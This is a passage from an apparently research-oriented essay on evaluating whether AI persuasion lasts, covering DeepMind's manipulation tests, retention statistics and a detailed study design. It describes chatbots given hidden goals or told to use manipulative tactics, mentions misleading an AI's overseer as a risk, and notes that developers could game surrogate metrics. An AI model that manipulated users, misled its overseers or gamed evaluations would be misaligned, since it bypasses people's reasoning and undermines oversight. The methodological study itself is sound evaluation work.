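The way DeepMind scored opinions would also make retention hard to calculate. People who had started on the opposite side from the AI counted as persuaded if they crossed the midpoint, so a move from 49 to 51 counted but one from 10 to 49 did not. The researchers then compared the odds of being persuaded. If 40% of people crossed the midpoint after talking with Gemini and 25% did after reading the cards, the odds ratio would be:

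$$\frac{0.40/0.60}{0.25/0.75} = 2$$

Because the cards were persuasive too, this ratio measures Gemini's advantage over a short text, not its whole effect. To calculate retention, DeepMind would need the average ratings and a control group that saw nothing persuasive.

The petition results are also hard to interpret. Participants saw a petition that matched their final opinion, and the researchers measured how often people signed one that matched the AI's goal. That rate can rise simply because more people end up agreeing with the AI. Suppose half of the people on each side are willing to sign. If 50% of people end up on the AI's side after reading the cards and 60% after talking with Gemini, 25% of the first group and 30% of the second would sign for the AI's goal, even though nobody has become more willing to sign petitions.

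For the policy conversations, the researchers had a language model check Gemini's replies for eight manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies when Gemini had instructions to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it only had a hidden goal. The researchers found no significant difference between the two versions' effects on opinions about policy, although a developer who only counted tactics would have thought the first version more than three times as dangerous.

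Results from India differed significantly from the British and American results in 22 of 24 comparisons. The UK AI Security Institute's retention figures come only from British adults, so they may not hold in other countries.

DeepMind uses these evaluations to test its models and is looking for an ethical way to study deeply held personal beliefs (King, 2026, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*). The Saudi counselors' experience with quick recantations suggests that a single session would be a particularly poor test of such beliefs.

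### Is it reasonable to leave out duration?

Following people up is expensive. In the UK study, AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 by the follow-up. If answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, a study needs about 60 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the first effect, and about 2,700 for the second. Only about 69% of participants returned, so a company would have to start with roughly 3,900 per group. It would also have to wait months for the results while competitors released new models.

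Testing immediately is also usually the more cautious choice. Since most effects shrink, a model that hardly moves anyone on the first day is unlikely to have a large effect a year later, unless there is a sleeper effect. Some harm also doesn't depend on a lasting belief. A fraud victim may see through the lie the next morning, after the money is gone. Akbulut and colleagues treat manipulation as a harm in itself, even when it fails, because it is an attempt to bypass a person's reasoning.

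Although a small immediate effect can reassure a company, current models can move opinions on policy by more than 10 points in one conversation. How much of the change lasts varies widely, as the contrast between British policy opinions and doubts about conspiracy theories shows. Retention also affects how much influence builds up over repeated conversations, which DeepMind's threshold explicitly covers.

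Companies don't need a new follow-up study for every model, which weakens the objection that follow-ups cost too much. The EU's code lets them reuse parts of earlier assessments that are still appropriate and collect evidence about a model's effects after release. It is therefore reasonable not to measure how long persuasion lasts when the harm is immediate, but not when the harm depends on what people still believe months later.

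### Which risks require lasting change

El-Sayed and colleagues (2024) divide the harms of AI persuasion into eight kinds, including economic, physical, psychological and political harm. To decide whether it matters that a change in belief lasts, it is more useful to ask how long a person has to stay persuaded for the harm to occur, because this can vary within one kind of harm. For example, one bad investment and years of bad financial decisions are both economic harms.

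| Risk | How long the belief must last | Does persistence matter? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fraud | Until the victim pays | Usually not |
| Misleading an official or an AI's overseer | Until they make the decision | Usually not |
| Election interference | Until people vote | Depends on the timing |
| Bad health advice | From one dose to years of treatment | Depends on the decision |
| Manipulating public opinion | Months or years, unless someone repeats the message | Yes |
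| Radicalization | Usually until the person joins a group or acts | Usually |

Some of the most serious risks are in the second row, because an overseer who is misled only briefly can still do permanent damage. For these risks, developers should test whether people take the action, and a follow-up survey would add little.

For election interference, a same-day test is a reasonable guide to the effect of a message sent on the last day of a campaign, but not of one sent in the summer.

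The EU's code gives radicalizing content as an example of a risk to consider. Extremist beliefs usually have to last for some time before someone joins a group or prepares an attack, and a recruiter may keep in touch throughout. To measure the risk of radicalization, developers would need to test repeated conversations and check which beliefs remain after the conversations end.

Same-day tests are least adequate for measuring effects on public opinion. The EU and OpenAI both define manipulation to include attempts to undermine democratic processes, which can mean changing what millions of people think about a government or a minority for years. A small shift in their views that lasted could do far more of this damage than a much larger one that faded after a day.

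## How should an evaluation of durable persuasion be designed?

Suppose a government institute wants to know whether a new chatbot could create lasting support for a policy, such as a charge for driving into the city center, and has money for one large study. Most of the mistakes it could make have already occurred in deradicalization programs and earlier AI experiments, so it can design each part of the study to avoid one of them.

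### The claim and the date

Before recruiting anyone, the institute should publish the claim it will test, specifying the treatment, the comparison, the outcome, the size of the effect and the date so that others can check it. The judge who ran Yemen's religious debates claimed 98% success but left it unclear what would count as a failure. The institute might claim that one ten-minute conversation with the chatbot raises average agreement with the charge by at least 1.5 points out of 100 after ten months, compared with a conversation about something else. Ten months would make sense if the city planned to vote on the charge then.

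A researcher who surveys people on five dates and reports the best result has five chances of finding an effect by luck. If the five results were independent, the risk of at least one false positive would be about 23% instead of 5%. Choosing subgroups after seeing the results also raises this risk. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, the faint effect that remained after a week was strongest among the most extreme partisans. The institute should trust a similar pattern only if it predicted the pattern in advance or finds it again in new participants.

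### Comparison groups

The institute should randomly assign people to the persuasive chatbot or a neutral conversation, and include both groups in every survey. The neutral conversation needs careful design. Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, randomly divided 811 Americans into two groups and had GPT-4o argue one group toward a middle position on aid to Ukraine. The control group also discussed Ukraine with a chatbot, so merely thinking about the subject could not explain the difference between the groups. But the control chatbot had instructions to make people feel validated and more confident in their opinions. If it succeeded, it may have kept them from moderating their views on their own, which would make the persuasive chatbot look more effective than it was.

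A chat about an unrelated topic, as in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, avoids this. The measured effect then includes the effect of simply thinking about the policy, but an unrelated chat is the better choice here because the institute wants to know the chatbot's whole effect.

The groups should also be about the same size. In the Save the Children experiment, 1,528 people talked with AI and only 341 were in the control group. That comparison was about as precise as one between two groups of 558.

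A third group should get the same arguments from a person or a written text, because a lasting effect may have little to do with AI. In their study of opinions on college tuition for undocumented immigrants, Chen and colleagues showed some participants a three-minute video of a teacher instead of the chatbot. After five weeks, 57% of the chatbot's effect and 56% of the video's remained. Without the video group, the chatbot's effect might have seemed unusually durable.

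The third group can't replace the neutral one. In a second experiment, Walter compared GPT-4o with a written text and with people who could earn $1 for changing their partner's mind, all supplied with the same arguments about immigration. Each reduced polarization by roughly 10%. But the experiment had no neutral group, and Walter had excluded everyone who started at the midpoint of the scale. Some of the remaining participants would have answered closer to the middle the second time by chance, so part of that 10% may be regression to the mean.

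### Five surveys after the conversation

| Time | What participants do | Mistake it guards against |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before | Answer several questions about the charge | Groups that differed from the start |
| Right after | Answer again, except for a random half | Answers repeated from memory |
| One week | Answer again, except for the same half | Missing a fast early loss |
| One month | Answer, then half read a counterargument | Mistaking persistence for resistance |
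| Three months | Answer a survey that seems unrelated | Polite answers and false compliance |
| Ten months | Make a costly choice, then answer again | Stopping too early, or relying on words alone |

Several surveys are necessary because two measurements can't show whether an effect is still shrinking. But repeated surveys can help preserve the effect. In experiments with *Bad News*, a game that teaches people to recognize misinformation, the benefit held steady for at least three months when researchers tested players regularly, but faded substantially within two months when they didn't. Half of the participants should therefore skip the early surveys. If the effect at ten months is much larger among participants who took every survey, the surveys were probably helping to maintain it.

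The institute can model the seemingly unrelated survey on Walter, who contacted people again after about a month under a different researcher name. The new survey had its own layout and colors and included filler questions, and 70.1% of the original participants took it. But its question about Ukraine was identical to the earlier one, so some people may have recognized it. The institute could reword its question, as long as both groups get the new wording. If the effect vanished in this survey and reappeared in the openly connected one at ten months, ordinary fading could not explain the difference, and the institute should suspect that participants were answering politely.

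The costly choice should come before the opinion questions on the last day, so that nobody acts just to match an answer given a minute earlier. It should also be something that many people will do. Walter offered participants ready-made messages to send to their representative in Congress, but too few people took one for a useful comparison between the two groups. If 2% of the neutral group acted and the chatbot doubled that, the institute would need about 1,140 people in each group to detect the difference, because rare outcomes require large samples. Reoffending is hard to study for the same reason. The institute could instead give everyone £2 to keep or to divide between a group that supports the charge and one that opposes it, so that generosity isn't mistaken for persuasion.

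### Resistance to a counterargument

At one month, a random half of each group should read a good argument against the charge and state their opinion again. This has to include people who had the neutral conversation, because the argument will lower their support too. In this invented example, the counterargument lowers the persuaded group's support by 6 points. That is more than the chatbot's effect at one month, but half of that effect remains when the two groups are compared.

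| After one month | Persuasive chat | Neutral chat | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No counterargument | 44 | 40 | 4 |
| Counterargument | 38 | 36 | 2 |

Resistance to persuasion can fade too, so the delay before testing matters. Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*, had people read a message that described the scientific consensus on climate change and warned of attempts to mislead them. Participants then saw a misleading petition either immediately or about 8 or 29 days later. The message's protective effect was 0.74 standard deviations at first, 0.38 after 8 days and 0.28 after 29. A test on the first day alone would have found more than twice the protection that remained after a month.

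In that experiment, each person saw the petition at only one of the three times, so an early challenge could not affect how they responded to a later one. The institute's participants will answer two more surveys, so it can check whether people whose new views weakened regain them, as the Miami voters did after seeing a hostile ad. Its overall result at ten months will be an average over people who did and didn't read the counterargument. That is acceptable because the same proportion of each group reads it, and people in a real city would hear objections anyway.

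### How many people the study needs

The number of people needed in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of $\delta$ points, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, is approximately:

$$n = \frac{2\,\sigma^2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{\delta^2}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the *residual standard deviation*, the spread in people's answers that their earlier answers don't explain. With $\sigma = 20$, the formula becomes $6{,}272/\delta^2$.

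| Survey | Expected effect | Answers needed per group | Recruits per group if half return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right after | 10 points | 63 | |
| One month | 4 points | 390 | 780 |
| Ten months | 1.5 points | 2,800 | 5,600 |

A study designed around the immediate effect would therefore be far too small for the question about durability. The chance error in a group's average shrinks only with the square root of the number of people. To see an effect half as large equally clearly, researchers have to halve the error, which takes four times as many people. If $R$ is retention, then:

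$$n_{\text{later}} = \frac{n_{\text{immediate}}}{R^2}$$

At a retention of 15%, that is 63 divided by 0.0225, or 2,800.

Anything else that dilutes an effect also increases the number of responses a study needs. Broockman, Kalla and Sekhon (2017), in *The Design of Field Experiments With Survey Outcomes*, give the example of canvassers who change opinions by 5 percentage points but reach only one in five of the voters they try to visit. The average effect across all those voters is 1 point, so the study needs about 80,000 survey responses instead of 3,200. Giving the control group a neutral visit solves the problem, because researchers can then compare only the people in each group who opened the door. The institute can do the same with people who begin their assigned chat, as long as nobody can tell beforehand which kind of chat they will get. It should not drop people who quit halfway through,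 since the chatbot's arguments may have made them leave.

The first survey saves a lot of money. If answers have a standard deviation of 25 and the correlation between the first and last answers is 0.6, the residual standard deviation is:

$$25 \times \sqrt{1 - 0.6^2} = 20$$

This reduces the number of people needed by 36%. Information about age or party is a poor substitute. Broockman and colleagues mention a study in which commercial and administrative data explained so little of the variation in voters' answers that using the data would have reduced the sample needed by only 0.5%. Averaging several questions about the charge also helps, since careless answers partly cancel out. But the correlation may weaken over ten months. If it fell to 0.5, the institute would need about 3,270 answers per group instead of 2,800, so it should recruit some extra people.

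The test of resistance needs more participants because it compares two effects. Detecting the loss of 2 points in the example above would take about 6,300 people per group. If participants also state their opinion just before they read the counterargument or, for the other half, something irrelevant, the residual standard deviation might fall to 10 and the number needed to about 1,600 per group.

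With three groups of 5,600, the institute would recruit 16,800 people. At £12 an hour, the rate Hackenburg and colleagues paid, half an hour of each person's time would cost about £100,000 in total, plus the recruitment company's fees. A large AI company could easily afford that, so the ten-month wait is the bigger obstacle.

### People who don't return

Suppose 500 people in each group opposed the charge at the start and 500 supported it, and the chatbot annoyed some opponents, who ignored the final survey.

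| | Persuasive chat: returned | Mean | Neutral chat: returned | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opponents | 300 | 34 | 375 | 30 |
| Supporters | 375 | 64 | 375 | 60 |
| Everyone who returned | 675 | 50.7 | 750 | 45 |

The chatbot's effect is 4 points among both opponents and supporters, but a simple comparison of the persuasive group with the other group gives 5.7 points, because more people with low scores dropped out of the persuasive group.

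The institute would notice the problem by comparing the return rates of 67.5% and 75%. It also has to compare return rates separately for opponents and supporters, because a chatbot that drove opponents away and made supporters more willing to answer could leave the overall rates equal while changing who remained in each group.

It can then correct the imbalance by *reweighting*, or counting some people more heavily to stand in for similar people who left. Each returning opponent in the persuasive group counts as 500/300, or 1.67 people, and each returning supporter as 500/375, or 1.33. The group's mean becomes 49, and the effect is 4 points again.

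Reweighting works only if the opponents who returned resemble those who left. If they don't, the institute can still calculate upper and lower limits for the effect. In the neutral group, 75 more opponents returned than in the persuasive group, and nobody knows which 75 the persuasive chatbot would have driven away. Suppose the 75 opponents with the highest scores in the neutral group average 58. Without them, the group's mean is 23, and the effect among opponents is 34 − 23 = 11 points. If the 75 with the lowest scores average 6, the mean without them is 36, and the effect is −2 points. Averaging these effects with the 4 points among supporters gives limits of 1 and 7.5 points for the whole sample, before allowing for sampling error.

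These are called *Lee bounds*, and they assume that the chatbot only ever discouraged people from returning. When return rates differed between groups in two of their experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues used these bounds to account for people who dropped out on the day of the conversation, and AI still outperformed human persuaders. In the example, though, return rates differ by 7.5 percentage points, which makes the range wider than the effect. Preventing dropout is much better than correcting for it. The institute could survey everyone twice before the conversation and randomly assign only those who answered both times, since they have shown they come back. The results would then apply only to reliable survey takers, who may react to a chatbot differently from other people.

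### Reporting what remains

Retention becomes very uncertain when the immediate effect is small. Suppose two chatbots each have an effect of 1.5 points after ten months, and each study has 2,800 people per group, so every effect has a margin of error of about 1 point.

| Immediate effect | Effect at ten months | Retention | Approximate 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 points | 1.5 points | 15% | 4% to 26% |
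| 2 points | 1.5 points | 75% | 10% to 140% |

The two chatbots have the same remaining effect, although the second appears to produce far more durable change. Most of that apparent advantage could be due to chance, because a 1-point error changes the result much more when researchers divide by 2 than when they divide by 10.

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* shows how imprecise a retention estimate from a small study can be. The researchers calculated an index of how far people had moved in the chatbot's direction, relative to their first rating. The index apparently nearly doubled, from 0.087 right after the persuasive conversation to 0.158 two weeks later. Subtracting the index for the neutral conversation leaves effects of 0.107 and 0.128, or retention of 120%. But the test reported for the later effect implies an interval of roughly 0.004 to 0.25,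 so retention could be anywhere from about 4% to 235%, even if we treat the immediate effect as exact.

The institute should therefore report both effects in points, with their intervals, and put retention beside them. If the immediate effect is only two or three times its margin of error, the institute would do better to leave retention out. The city needs to know how many points of support are left on the day of the vote, which a retention percentage doesn't show.

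### A result about an old model

By the time a ten-month study ends, the company has usually replaced the chatbot. In March 2026, Chen and colleagues found that newer models were more persuasive than campaign ads, whereas results published ten months earlier had found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not. Among the newer models, Claude was the most persuasive and Grok the least. A ten-month follow-up on Claude 3.7 Sonnet that began when the earlier results appeared would have ended just as the model became outdated.

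Old results are still useful if how opinions fade depends more on people and topics than on the model. The similar retention for the chatbot and the teacher's video suggests it may, but that evidence covers only one issue over five weeks. If the pattern held more widely, the institute could measure a new model's effect after a month and predict how much would last beyond that.

### Predicting late effects from early ones

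A *surrogate outcome* is an early measurement that researchers use to predict a later one. The simplest kind is the early effect on the same question, which researchers multiply by a conversion factor to predict the later effect. If earlier chatbots had an effect of 4 points after one month and 1.5 points after ten months, the factor is 1.5/4, or 0.375. A new chatbot with an effect of 6 points after one month should then have an effect of about 2.3 points after ten months.

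*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026), following work by Susan Athey and colleagues, sets out the conditions under which such predictions are valid. The new experiment must have comparable groups, which random assignment provides. The treatment must also affect the late outcome only through what the early measurements capture. Suppose one chatbot persuades people with facts and another with flattery, and both raise agreement by 6 points after a month. If only the first chatbot's effect lasts, the same factor can't correctly predict the later effects of both.

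Finally, the relationship between early and late outcomes must be the same in the new study as in the old ones. It would change if a fierce campaign against the charge began halfway through the new study, or if people had learned to distrust chatbots since the old studies were done.

More early measurements can improve the predictions. Maertens and colleagues found that how much people remembered of the message was the best predictor of lasting protection against misinformation. Memory may be less useful for evaluating chatbots, since the Waterloo thesis on free trade and kidney markets found that remembering the argument accurately made no difference to how much people's attitudes changed.

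Researchers can also get the factor wrong by calculating it from individuals instead of experiments. Most people who support a charge in January still support it in November, whatever a chatbot told them. Researchers who calculated the factor from these people might expect 80% of the chatbot's effect to last when only 15% does. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes this problem, in which an unmeasured influence on both the early and late outcomes makes the predicted effect too large. In the worst case, called the *surrogate paradox*, the early effect is positive and the late one is negative.

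Technology companies have the most experience with surrogates. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) checked whether 14 days of data could replace 63 when Netflix tested changes to its recommendations. The two periods led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time, partly because most changes had no detectable effect. Of the changes that looked beneficial after 14 days, 79% still did after 63, but relying on the 14-day data would have missed 35% of the changes that looked beneficial after 63.

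Long-term effects are harder to predict from early results for persuasion than for Netflix's recommendations. Netflix's 63-day outcome was an average over all 63 days, so it included the 14 days used to predict it. Netflix users also kept seeing the changed recommendations, whereas the institute's participants talk to the chatbot once.

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports that 26 experts from online platforms and universities largely agreed that effects rarely reverse, though their size can change a lot. At Pinterest, for example, a notification badge raised daily use by 7% at first and by 2.5% in the long run. In one exception, Facebook sent people fewer notifications, and they spent less time on the site at first but more after a year.

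The experts also generally agreed that a surrogate works well only for experiments of the same kind. One warned that a company can ruin a surrogate by optimizing for it, for instance by sending notifications every seven days to raise activity on day seven. An AI developer could do the same by having its chatbot message users the day before the one-month survey.

A standing panel would let the institute test whether surrogates work for persuasion. Every three months, it would recruit new people and randomly assign them to the latest chatbots, a neutral conversation, or the same older model each time. The institute should download the older model's weights so that no company can withdraw or update it. If the older model's effects began to last longer, the cause would have to be a change in the public or the news.

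For each new chatbot, the institute would publish a prediction after one month and check it after ten. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) describes a similar check in which researchers predicted revenue over 18 months and later compared the prediction with actual revenue. From the first month onward, the predicted effect was indistinguishable from the true one.

One group of recruits isn't enough to estimate the conversion factor precisely. With a margin of error of about 1 point on the late effect, the factor of 0.375 could be anywhere from about 0.11 to 0.64, and the prediction for the new chatbot anywhere from 0.7 to 3.8 points. Four groups with the same average effects would narrow the prediction to between 1.5 and 3 points, but the institute would have to wait until 19 months after the first conversations for the fourth group's results.

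Chance can also make a surrogate look better than it is. If the persuaded group happens to contain slightly more natural supporters of the charge, its measured early and late effects will both be too high, and the two will seem related even if the chatbot did nothing. Sigerson and colleagues suggest randomly splitting each experiment in two and comparing the early effect in one half with the late effect in the other, so that the same chance imbalance can't affect both. They still conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long experiment.

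### What a null result allows the institute to say

Suppose the effect after ten months is 0.2 points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 1.2. The institute can say that any remaining effect on average support is probably no more than 1.2 points, but not that the chatbot's influence has disappeared. Hackenburg and colleagues likewise detected no lasting effect from human persuaders, but the top of the interval, 1.9 points, is as large as the effect they detected for AI.

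The institute has to decide beforehand how small an effect must be to count as negligible. If it chose 1 point and the true effect was zero, it would need about 6,300 answers per group to have an 80% chance of an interval that ended below 1. A study that precise can be well worth doing even if it finds no effect. Broockman and colleagues, for example, estimated the effect of a door-to-door campaign about abortion precisely enough to treat the absence of an effect as a finding. A study with 60 people per group that finds no effect after ten months shows almost nothing, because it would probably have missed an effect of 5 points.

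It would help to include a treatment whose effect is already known to last, such as a conversation debunking a conspiracy theory. If that effect seemed to be gone after two months, the institute should suspect a problem with its survey before concluding anything about the chatbot. Detecting a change of 17 points would rule out gross errors, such as matching people to the wrong earlier answers, but it wouldn't prove that the study could detect a change of 1 point.

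A null result also applies only to what the institute tested. The institute could tell the city that a single conversation in January is unlikely to raise average support by more than about a point in November, but not that the chatbot would have no influence on the vote if it talked to the same people again in October.
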